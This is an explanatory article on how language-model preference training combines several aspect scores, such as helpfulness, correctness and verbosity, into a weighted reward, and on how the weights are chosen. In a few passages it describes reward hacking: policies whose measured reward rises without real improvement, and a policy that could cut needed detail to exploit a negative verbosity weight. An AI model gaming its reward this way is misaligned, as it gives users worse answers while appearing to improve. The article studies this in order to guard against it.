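# Weighted multi-aspect rewards in language model alignment, and how the weights are chosen

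## Background: from a single preference label to several scores

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict text in general, then fine-tune it on example answers. The resulting model can hold a conversation but still gives many unhelpful or harmful answers. In the next stage, preference training, people or another language model compare answers, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities towards the kind they favoured.

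Preference training usually relies on a single label for which of two answers is better. Some methods instead score each answer on several aspects, such as correctness and clarity, and combine the scores in a weighted sum. These methods reuse most of ordinary preference training, so this section describes that first.

### Preference pairs and reward models

The basic data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). Sometimes annotators rank more than two responses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure from OpenAI in which labellers typically ranked between four and nine. Each ranking is then split into pairs, so nine responses yield 36 pairs.

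To get from pairs to numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

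Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a probability of about 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a probability of about 95%. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

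A reward model is a network that estimates the hidden reward. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the common recipe: copy the language model, fit it with a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. The loss falls as the chosen response's reward climbs above the rejected one's. As Wang and colleagues point out, this loss gives every pair the same weight, whether the annotator found the choice obvious or nearly tossed a coin. The labels are also noisy. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for several older preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree that often with one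 another.

### Training the language model

With a reward model in hand, developers can apply reinforcement learning: the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The literature calls the model under training the policy, a usage that Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, set out along with the rest of the notation. The standard objective is

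$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the training objective penalizes this divergence.

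*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing a policy's movement away from its starting model: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic that supports the first reason. The researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, so some of the later gains appeared only in the scores from the reward model used for training. This is a case of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement that its designers wanted it to measure.

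Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the long-standing algorithm for this objective, keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model that predicts the expected reward. Most multi-aspect work uses one of two simpler methods.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the reward model and the value model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result, that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

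$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

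$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities. When training starts from the reference policy, both log-ratios are zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the expression inside the sigmoid is $0.1 \times (0.693 + 0.693) \approx 0.139$, and the loss has fallen to about 0.626. Each update pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, most strongly for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. The loss takes into account which response won,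 but not by how much or in what respect it was better.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, keeps the reward and drops only the value model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response $i$ from the group's mean reward and standard deviation, $A_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$. Training raises the probability of each token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative advantage. Rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Rewards of 20, 40, 40 and 60 would give the same advantages. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the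 reward provides no signal on that prompt. GRPO limits the size of each update as PPO does, but it subtracts the KL penalty as a separate term, while PPO-based training usually includes it in the reward. Some later variants omit the division by the standard deviation or the KL term. The recipe for OLMo 3, an open model from 2025, omits both, according to an updated edition of the survey by Wang and colleagues.

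### What one label leaves out

Suppose someone asks a model why the Earth has seasons. Response A is entirely correct but is one dense paragraph full of words like "obliquity" and "insolation". Response B explains the tilt of the Earth's axis in four plain sentences but gives the angle as 33 degrees, when it is a little over 23. An annotator who does not know the angle, or does not much care, picks B.

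The pair enters the dataset with B chosen and A rejected, exactly as it would if B were both clearer and more accurate. DPO will therefore raise the probability of B's whole text, including the wrong angle. One such pair does little harm, but a consistent bias among annotators would do more, and there is some evidence of one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores reflect many types of error but under-represent factuality and inconsistency, and that annotators prefer more assertive answers. It also offers preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive. Asking annotators about errors directly does not fully solve the problem, because assertive wording also skewed their marking of errors.

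A single score can reflect more than one quality. In the Anthropic work that Wang and colleagues describe, a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance on harmlessness, and the reverse also held, but one trained on both kinds of data handled both well. The relative weight of the two qualities is then implicit, however, because it depends on the mix of data and the annotators' preferences. A developer can neither determine it from the model nor set it directly.

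Separate scores make that exchange rate explicit. On a scale from 1 to 5, response A might get 5 for correctness and 2 for clarity, and response B 3 and 5. The weighted sum combines them as $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is the score on aspect $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The literature, including *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), also calls this linear scalarization. With equal weights of 0.5, B wins by 4.0 to 3.5. With 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on clarity, A wins by 4.1 to 3.6. The winner therefore depends on the weight vector, the list of weights, which someone has to choose by judgement, by fitting it to data, or by heuristic search, which means trying candidates and keeping the best.

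The same conflict arises between whole models. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a model trained only on a harmlessness reward reached the highest harmlessness score in its comparison, while its helpfulness dropped significantly. To describe such trade-offs, researchers borrow a term from economics. The Pareto front is the set of attainable outcomes in which no aspect can improve without another getting worse. Take four imaginary models and their average scores:

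| Model | Correctness | Clarity | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.5 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Q | 4.0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| R | 3.0 | 4.5 | Yes |
| S | 3.5 | 3.5 | No: Q is better on both |

Someone who cares only about these two aspects has no reason to use S. Choosing among P, Q and R requires deciding how much clarity a point of correctness is worth, because every move from one to another gains on one aspect and loses on the other. Papers therefore often compare training methods by their whole fronts and treat the method whose front lies further out as better. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* does this for helpfulness and harmlessness. A front in an experiment covers only the models that somebody trained, and a better method may push it outwards.

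### Four tests

Studies of these methods repeatedly use four public tests. One of them, RewardBench (Lambert et al.), tests reward models. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, drawn from chat, safety and reasoning. The result is the percentage of items on which the reward model scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing would get 50%.

The other three test a language model's answers, with a strong language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. The judge grades each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's and reports how often the judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, prefers the model's. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues,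 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which also reports a win rate against a GPT-4 baseline. It uses 500 difficult prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. All three reduce an answer's quality to one verdict or grade, so a model whose answers become clearer but less accurate can appear to have simply improved.

The judge models have biases. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But when they showed it two very similar answers and then swapped the order, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Answer length matters even more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from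 22.9% to 64.3%. Their statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, so the corrected figure is more reliable when a training method also lengthens answers. Small gaps on MT-Bench may also be unreliable. Among 20 leading models, Li and colleagues could confidently distinguish only 22.6% of pairs on MT-Bench, compared with 87.4% on their own Arena-Hard.

The scores quoted below come from 2024 models. They can still show whether one way of training beat another under the same conditions, but they are a poor guide to how well current systems perform. The tests have also changed. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that reward models score about 20 points lower on average on the new version than on the old.

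## How each aspect gets its score

A weighted sum needs one number per aspect for every response. People or a language model acting as judge can supply these numbers. But reinforcement learning continually produces new responses, and having people or a large judge model score each one quickly becomes expensive. So developers often train a reward model on existing ratings and use it to score new responses.

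### Ratings from people

Two public datasets from the chipmaker Nvidia are a good example of human ratings. For the earlier one, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, set out to record what makes one response more helpful than another, because models trained on bare preferences can learn to favour long answers merely for their length. About 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 responses on five aspects. A year later, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept the same aspects and the same scale from 0 to 4:

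| Aspect | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Of no use to the person asking | Does entirely what the person wanted |
| Correctness | All of it wrong | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Language a child can follow | The language of an expert |
| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Long for what the prompt asked |

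A higher score is better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Complexity and verbosity describe style, and the best score depends on the request. In one example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a user provides a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The reply "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A reply in a full sentence is just as correct and coherent, but it gets 3 for helpfulness, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity.

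In the original HelpSteer, a single Nvidia model wrote four responses to each prompt, and one annotator rated each response independently of the other three. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, always from different sources. These sources include several generations of Nvidia models and some human writers. Annotators rated the two responses in succession, which the researchers found gave better calibrated scores. At least three people rated each response, and if their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it.

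The researchers then kept the three ratings that agreed best, and Scale AI, the company that managed the annotators, removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with the rest. Finally, the researchers dropped every prompt where the helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than 2 points. This filtering removed about half of all annotations and left 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts.

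To measure agreement, Wang and colleagues used a version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that compares the disagreement between two annotators with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of responses to which one annotator gave score $i$ and the other $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the expected share if each annotator gave each score as often as they actually did, but without regard to the response. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because of the square, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

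The table shows kappa at the start of the HelpSteer2 project and in the final data, along with each aspect's correlation with helpfulness in both datasets. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Aspect | Kappa, initial | Kappa, final | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | – | – |
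| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Kappa improved partly because the instructions for awkward cases became clearer, and partly because discarding disagreements raises agreement among the ratings that remain. The last filter alone raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791. A new annotator would probably agree with the remaining ratings less than these figures suggest.

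The kappa for coherence is low partly because HelpSteer2 responses differed little in coherence, averaging 3.64 out of 4. This kind of kappa is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses. Combining it with the published standard deviations (1.27 for helpfulness, 0.65 for coherence) gives a random error of about 0.5 to 0.6 points in a single rating for both aspects. Annotators may therefore have been about as precise on coherence as on helpfulness, but the real differences between responses were much smaller for coherence.

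The correlations also changed between the datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more in HelpSteer2 because stronger models had made nearly every response coherent, so good responses differed from bad ones mainly in factual accuracy. They welcome the near-zero correlation for verbosity, since a reward model trained on such data is less likely to treat length as a sign of quality.

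Correctness was already the main predictor of helpfulness in the original dataset, HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues report that correctness and three other aspects together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness ratings. Correctness had a correlation of 0.853 with helpfulness, so it explains 72.7% of the variance alone, and the other three aspects added almost nothing. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains 89%. Part of the reason may be that the HelpSteer2 guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and include completeness under correctness, so an answer that skips part of the question loses points on both.

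### Language model judges

A model judge is cheaper than the roughly one thousand human annotators HelpSteer2 needed. An early example of this approach is UltraFeedback, a dataset Cui, Yuan and colleagues released in 2023, in which GPT-4 scored responses on aspects such as truthfulness and instruction following. In their HelpSteer paper the same year, Wang and colleagues were reluctant to trust such scores, especially where nobody had checked them against human judgement. They also pointed out that OpenAI's terms forbade using GPT-4's output to develop competing models.

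*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), which included a human check, uses a dataset called HelpSteer-2D. This dataset takes the responses from HelpSteer2 and replaces the human ratings with scores from GPT-4o. A program first splits each response into sentences, with special rules for code and tables. GPT-4o then rates every sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity, and either 0 or 4 on safety. Each aspect has its own prompt describing every score level, so that the rating on one aspect does not influence the next. GPT-4o writes a short comment on each sentence before giving a score.

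The result is a grid of scores, with a row for each sentence and a column for each aspect. For helpfulness, correctness and safety, the judge rates each sentence on its own. The completeness score measures how much of the request the response has covered so far, so it can never fall from one sentence to the next. Clarity tends to fall as a response grows longer and more repetitive.

When Li and colleagues need a single score per aspect for the whole response, they average the sentence scores for helpfulness and correctness, take the lowest sentence score for safety, and use the last sentence's score for completeness and clarity. With averaging, an error lowers the score less in a longer response. A judge might give 4, 0, 4 and 4 for correctness to the four-sentence explanation of the seasons that gave the tilt of the Earth's axis as 33 degrees, for an average of 3. The same mistake in an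 otherwise correct ten-sentence answer would leave an average of 3.6. For safety, a single sentence scored 0 would give the whole response a 0, regardless of its length.

Five people checked the judge's scores on each of 500 randomly chosen items. A score counted as correct unless at least three of them said it was wrong. By this measure, the judge's scores were correct 84.7% of the time for completeness, 87.3% for helpfulness, 91.1% for clarity, 94.9% for correctness and 99.4% for safety.

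These percentages are not comparable with HelpSteer2's kappas, although they look much better. People shown a score may accept it even if they would have put it a point higher or lower themselves, so agreement is easier to reach than when they score independently. The safety figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many unsafe sentences the sample contained. If there were very few, a judge that marked everything safe would have done nearly as well. Each prompt also contains both responses to a question, so their order could affect the judge's scores, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.

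### Regression reward models

An ordinary reward model learns which of two responses people prefer, while a regression reward model learns to predict the ratings people give each response. Wang and colleagues trained a regression reward model on HelpSteer2.

1. The model reads the prompt and the response together. At each token, its final layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarizes the text so far.
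2. The reward model keeps only the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at the token that marks the end of the response, since by then the network has read everything.
3. A linear layer turns $\mathbf{h}$ into five numbers, one for each aspect. For aspect $k$ it computes $\hat{r}_k = \mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_k$, where $\mathbf{v}_k$ and $b_k$ are learned parameters specific to that aspect.
4. Training adjusts the network and the linear layer to reduce the squared difference between these predictions and the human ratings $r_k$:

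$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left(\hat{r}_k - r_k\right)^2$$

The loss is then averaged over all the responses in a batch. For example, the full-sentence reply about religious comments had ratings of 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. If the model predicted 3.4, 3.6, 3.9, 1.2 and 1.5, the squared errors would be 0.16, 0.16, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25, and the loss for that reply would be their mean, 0.124. All five outputs depend on the same hidden state, so what the network learns for one aspect can affect the others.

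A regression model predicts scores on the annotators' fixed scale, so a 4 for correctness is meant to mean the same thing on every prompt. This makes the scores convenient to weight. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. Wang and colleagues also argue that predicting verbosity separately helps the model distinguish length from quality.

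However, with squared error, aspects whose ratings vary widely contribute more to the loss. Going by HelpSteer2's standard deviations, a model that always predicted the average rating on each aspect would incur about two thirds of its loss from helpfulness and correctness. Predicting coherence accurately therefore reduces the loss less, and when a response's coherence is hard to predict, a guess near the average of 3.64 is fairly safe.

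Better data made a large difference to these models. A reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which has far more rated responses. RewardBench requires one number per response, so the researchers combined the model's outputs using weights they found by search. More careful rating is a likely reason for the gap, but the prompts and responses also differed, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gap came from the annotators.

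A reward model can also learn from a judge's scores. Li and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer-2D, using Alibaba's Qwen2-72B as the base and applying the linear layer at the end of each sentence. After rounding, its scores matched the labels 99.6% of the time for safety, 87.0% for correctness, 81.5% for completeness, 74.5% for helpfulness and 71.5% for clarity. The labels came from the GPT-4 judge, so the reward model's errors add to any the judge made. For clarity, people had rejected about one in eleven of the judge's scores, and the reward model failed to match more than a quarter of the labels.

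### Can reward models tell aspects apart?

Most reward models output a single number, though their hidden states may still contain information about separate aspects. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that tests for this information. It covers harmlessness and the five HelpSteer aspects. For each aspect, the researchers freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier on its final hidden state to sort responses into categories, such as helpful and unhelpful. The easy version has two categories per aspect, and the hard version has three. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the reward depends on it.

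One of the stronger models, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. No model ranked near the top on every aspect. Huo and colleagues suggest that preference data may concentrate on some aspects and neglect others, or that current training methods balance them poorly.

The models differ most clearly on harmlessness, where accuracy on the easy version ranged from 54.5% to 90.9%. Since the two categories are nearly equal in size, 54.5% is close to chance. High scores on other aspects can be misleading. For complexity, the training data contain 12,016 responses labelled basic and only 1,859 labelled expert. Five of the sixteen models in the main results have the same accuracy on this aspect, 90.9%, as would be expected if their classifiers had labelled every response basic.

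Huo and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the language model it trains. They built ten reward models from two base models and varying amounts of preference data, used each to train the same language model with PPO, and had GPT-4 compare the results on each aspect. For each aspect, the reward model's accuracy and the trained model's win rate had a correlation above 0.8. The correlations may largely reflect that the better reward models were better on every aspect, since there were only ten and all were trained on samples from one collection. They are therefore weaker evidence that improving one aspect's score would improve that aspect in the trained model.

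### Halo effects and noisy scores

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression, or one striking quality, influences the ratings of other qualities. An annotator who likes an answer may give it an extra point for coherence. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* similarly found that assertive wording skewed how annotators marked errors.

The HelpSteer2 guidelines encourage annotators to keep aspects separate. In one example, a response that blames eczema on a tainted soul and recommends spiritual guidance gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence, because it is easy to follow. Even so, the published figures suggest that errors on different aspects are related. Even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality, independent rating errors would limit the correlation between their scores to at most about 0.92, given averages of three ratings and a kappa of 0.79 between single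 ratings. The actual correlation is 0.943. This calculation is rough because kappa only approximates the reliability measure it requires. Related errors also don't have to come from a halo effect, since an annotator who overlooks a false statement will overrate both aspects.

HelpSteer-2D uses a separate prompt for each aspect, which removes one cause of such effects because no prompt includes the judge's earlier ratings. The definitions still overlap, however. The correctness prompt requires that no necessary details be missing, which completeness also measures.

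Related errors matter because they don't cancel when scores are added. If the score on aspect $i$ has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the errors on aspects $i$ and $j$, then the variance of the error in the weighted sum is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_R) = \sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

If two aspects each have a weight of 0.5 and an error of 0.6 points, their weighted sum has an error of about 0.42 points when the errors are independent. When the errors are identical, the sum's error stays at 0.6 points, so adding the second aspect doesn't make the total more reliable.

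A larger weight cannot make a noisy score more accurate either. Suppose two responses truly differ by half a point in coherence, and one annotator rates each with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.6. The ratings put the responses in the right order about 72% of the time. For a true difference of 1.5 points, which is much more common for helpfulness, this rises to about 96%. Doubling the weight on coherence doubles both the true difference and the error, so the order is still wrong about 28% of the time, but the mistakes have twice the influence on the total. Averaging three independent ratings of each response raises the 72% to about 85%.

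Noise also shrinks the weights that researchers estimate by using aspect scores to predict people's choices or overall ratings in a regression. With a single aspect, the estimated weight is roughly the true weight multiplied by the score's reliability. One HelpSteer2 coherence rating has a reliability of about 0.43, so the estimate would be less than half the true weight. If a more reliable aspect is correlated with coherence, as correctness probably is, the regression can assign part of the missing weight to that aspect. A small estimated weight on coherence may therefore reflect unreliable ratings as much as a lack of interest in coherent answers.

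## What a weight does in a weighted sum

With $k$ aspects, aspect scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the weighted sum is

$$R = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_k s_k$$

Each weight is the amount by which the total rises when that aspect's score rises by one point and the others stay the same. Suppose a developer scores every response from 0 to 4 on five aspects and gives correctness the largest weight:

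| Aspect | Weight | Response A | Response B | A's lead in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | +0.3 |
| Correctness | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Safety | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | +0.2 |
| Clarity | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.1 | 3.4 | −0.3 |

A scores higher than B on helpfulness, but B has the higher weighted sum. A's advantages in helpfulness and completeness raise its total by only 0.5 relative to B's, while its two-point deficit in correctness lowers it by 0.8.

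A different weight vector can reverse this order. Suppose the weights on safety, completeness and clarity stay at 0.1 each and all five still add up to 1. Helpfulness and correctness then share the remaining 0.7, and A's lead is

$$(0.7 - w_{\text{corr}}) - 2w_{\text{corr}} + 0.2 = 0.9 - 3w_{\text{corr}}$$

A and B tie when the correctness weight is 0.3. A has the higher total below that weight and B above it. If a developer uses the totals only to label one response chosen and the other rejected, any correctness weight between 0.3 and 0.7 produces the same label for this pair. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the totals, so the exact weight can matter there even when the order does not change.

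Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, but it can change the trained model. The best policy under the standard objective depends on the reward divided by the KL coefficient $\beta$, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards, as GRPO does.

### Weight and spread

Safety made no difference between A and B because both scored 4, and it would have made none even with a weight of 0.5. A weight affects a ranking only by scaling the differences between responses' scores, so an aspect's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. If the scores on aspect $i$ have standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the term $w_i s_i$ has standard deviation $|w_i|\sigma_i$.

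In HelpSteer2, the standard deviation is 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.65 for coherence. If each has a weight of 0.5, the weighted terms have standard deviations of 0.64 and 0.32. Given the correlation of 0.50 between the two aspects, the weighted sum would have a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness and 0.76 with coherence. Weights of about 0.34 for helpfulness and 0.66 for coherence would give the two terms the same standard deviation.

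The same gap appears in weights researchers have used. Wang and colleagues scored responses for training by adding 0.65 times helpfulness, 0.8 times correctness and 0.45 times coherence. Coherence has 24% of the total weight, but if the reward model's scores vary as much as the human ratings do, its term accounts for only about 14% of the sum of the three terms' standard deviations.

These standard deviations are calculated across all prompts, whereas training mostly compares responses to the same prompt. If an aspect's score varies a lot between easy and hard prompts but hardly at all between responses to the same prompt, it will influence training less than its published standard deviation suggests.

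A developer can remove the effect of spread by dividing each score by its standard deviation before weighting, but this isn't always desirable. When nearly all responses are coherent, as in HelpSteer2, it may be right for coherence to have little influence. Dividing by a small standard deviation also enlarges rating errors along with real differences.

### Aspects that nearly coincide

When two aspects are highly correlated, it matters little how a developer divides weight between them. Moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from helpfulness to correctness changes a response's total by $\delta(s_{\text{corr}} - s_{\text{help}})$, so the effect depends on how far the two scores differ. The variance of that difference is

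$$\sigma_{\text{help}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{corr}}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{help}}\sigma_{\text{corr}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the aspects. In HelpSteer2 both standard deviations are about 1.27 and the correlation is 0.943. The variance is therefore about $1.61 + 1.61 - 3.04 = 0.18$, and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Moving 0.1 of weight typically shifts a total by about 0.04 points, on a scale where the totals themselves vary by nearly a full point. Moving the same amount from helpfulness to coherence would shift totals by about 0.11.

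The split between helpfulness and correctness matters more for some responses than the averages suggest. Response A scored 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, a difference almost five standard deviations from the HelpSteer2 average. Moving 0.1 of weight from one score to the other changes A's total by 0.2. Such responses are rare in that dataset, but they include the persuasive, mistaken answers that separate scores are supposed to catch. A developer who tests weights on ordinary data could find that the split hardly matters and still choose weights that work badly for these responses.

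### Negative weights

A weight can be negative, in which case a higher score on that aspect lowers the total. The aspect with a negative weight is usually verbosity. Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the reward model built on Llama 3 70B the best results on RewardBench, and arrived at 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. For a larger model, the verbosity weight was −0.33.

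In the HelpSteer2 example about religious comments, the reply "No" gets a total of 7.6 with the 70B weights, and the full-sentence reply gets 6.7. The longer reply loses 0.65 for scoring a point lower on helpfulness and 0.8 for its two points of verbosity, and it gains 0.55 for complexity.

The reward model's predictions of helpfulness and correctness may be slightly too high for long answers, and the negative weight on verbosity would correct this. The weight may also be negative because the chosen responses in RewardBench tend to be the shorter ones. The weights alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that people dislike long answers, since verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness in the human ratings.

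A negative weight is risky in training because it rewards lowering the score, however low the score already is. The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe a verbosity of 2 as an adequate length for the request. With a weight of −0.4, though, going from 2 to 0 adds 0.8 to the total, just as going from 4 to 2 does. One more point of correctness adds the same amount. A policy could therefore increase its reward by removing details that the reader needs, as long as its correctness score falls by less than a point.

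Wang and colleagues left complexity and verbosity out of the score they used for training. In a separate method, which trains a model to write responses with requested aspect scores, they got better responses by requesting 2 for both than by requesting 4. This suggests that an intermediate length is best. A developer could include this preference in the weighted sum by penalizing distance from a target score, for example with $-0.4\,|s_{\text{verb}} - 2|$.

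The sign of a weight also depends on how the developer defines the aspect. Since $-0.4s = 0.4(4 - s) - 1.6$, a negative weight on verbosity gives the same ranking as a positive weight on conciseness, defined as 4 minus verbosity. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, rule out negative weights. Their reward model learns unnamed hidden factors and forces both the factors and their weights to be zero or positive, so a preference for brevity could enter only through a factor that rises as answers get shorter. To remove misleading features such as length from the reward, the model pushes most factors and weights towards zero.

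### When strengths offset a serious fault

A weighted sum lets a high score on one aspect make up for a low score on another. If the worked example included a response C that scored 0 on safety and 4 on every other aspect, its total would be 3.6. C would beat both A and B despite being entirely unsafe.

If the developer raises the safety weight and shrinks the others in proportion, C falls behind B once the safety weight passes about 0.14. A safe response that scored only 2 on the other four aspects would need a safety weight above 0.33 to beat C, and one that scored 0 on them would need more than 0.5. If safety is scored only 0 or 4, a weight above 0.5 guarantees that every safe response beats every unsafe one, but it leaves less than half the weight for the other four aspects. If safety had intermediate scores too, a trivial difference in safety could outweigh a large difference in correctness.

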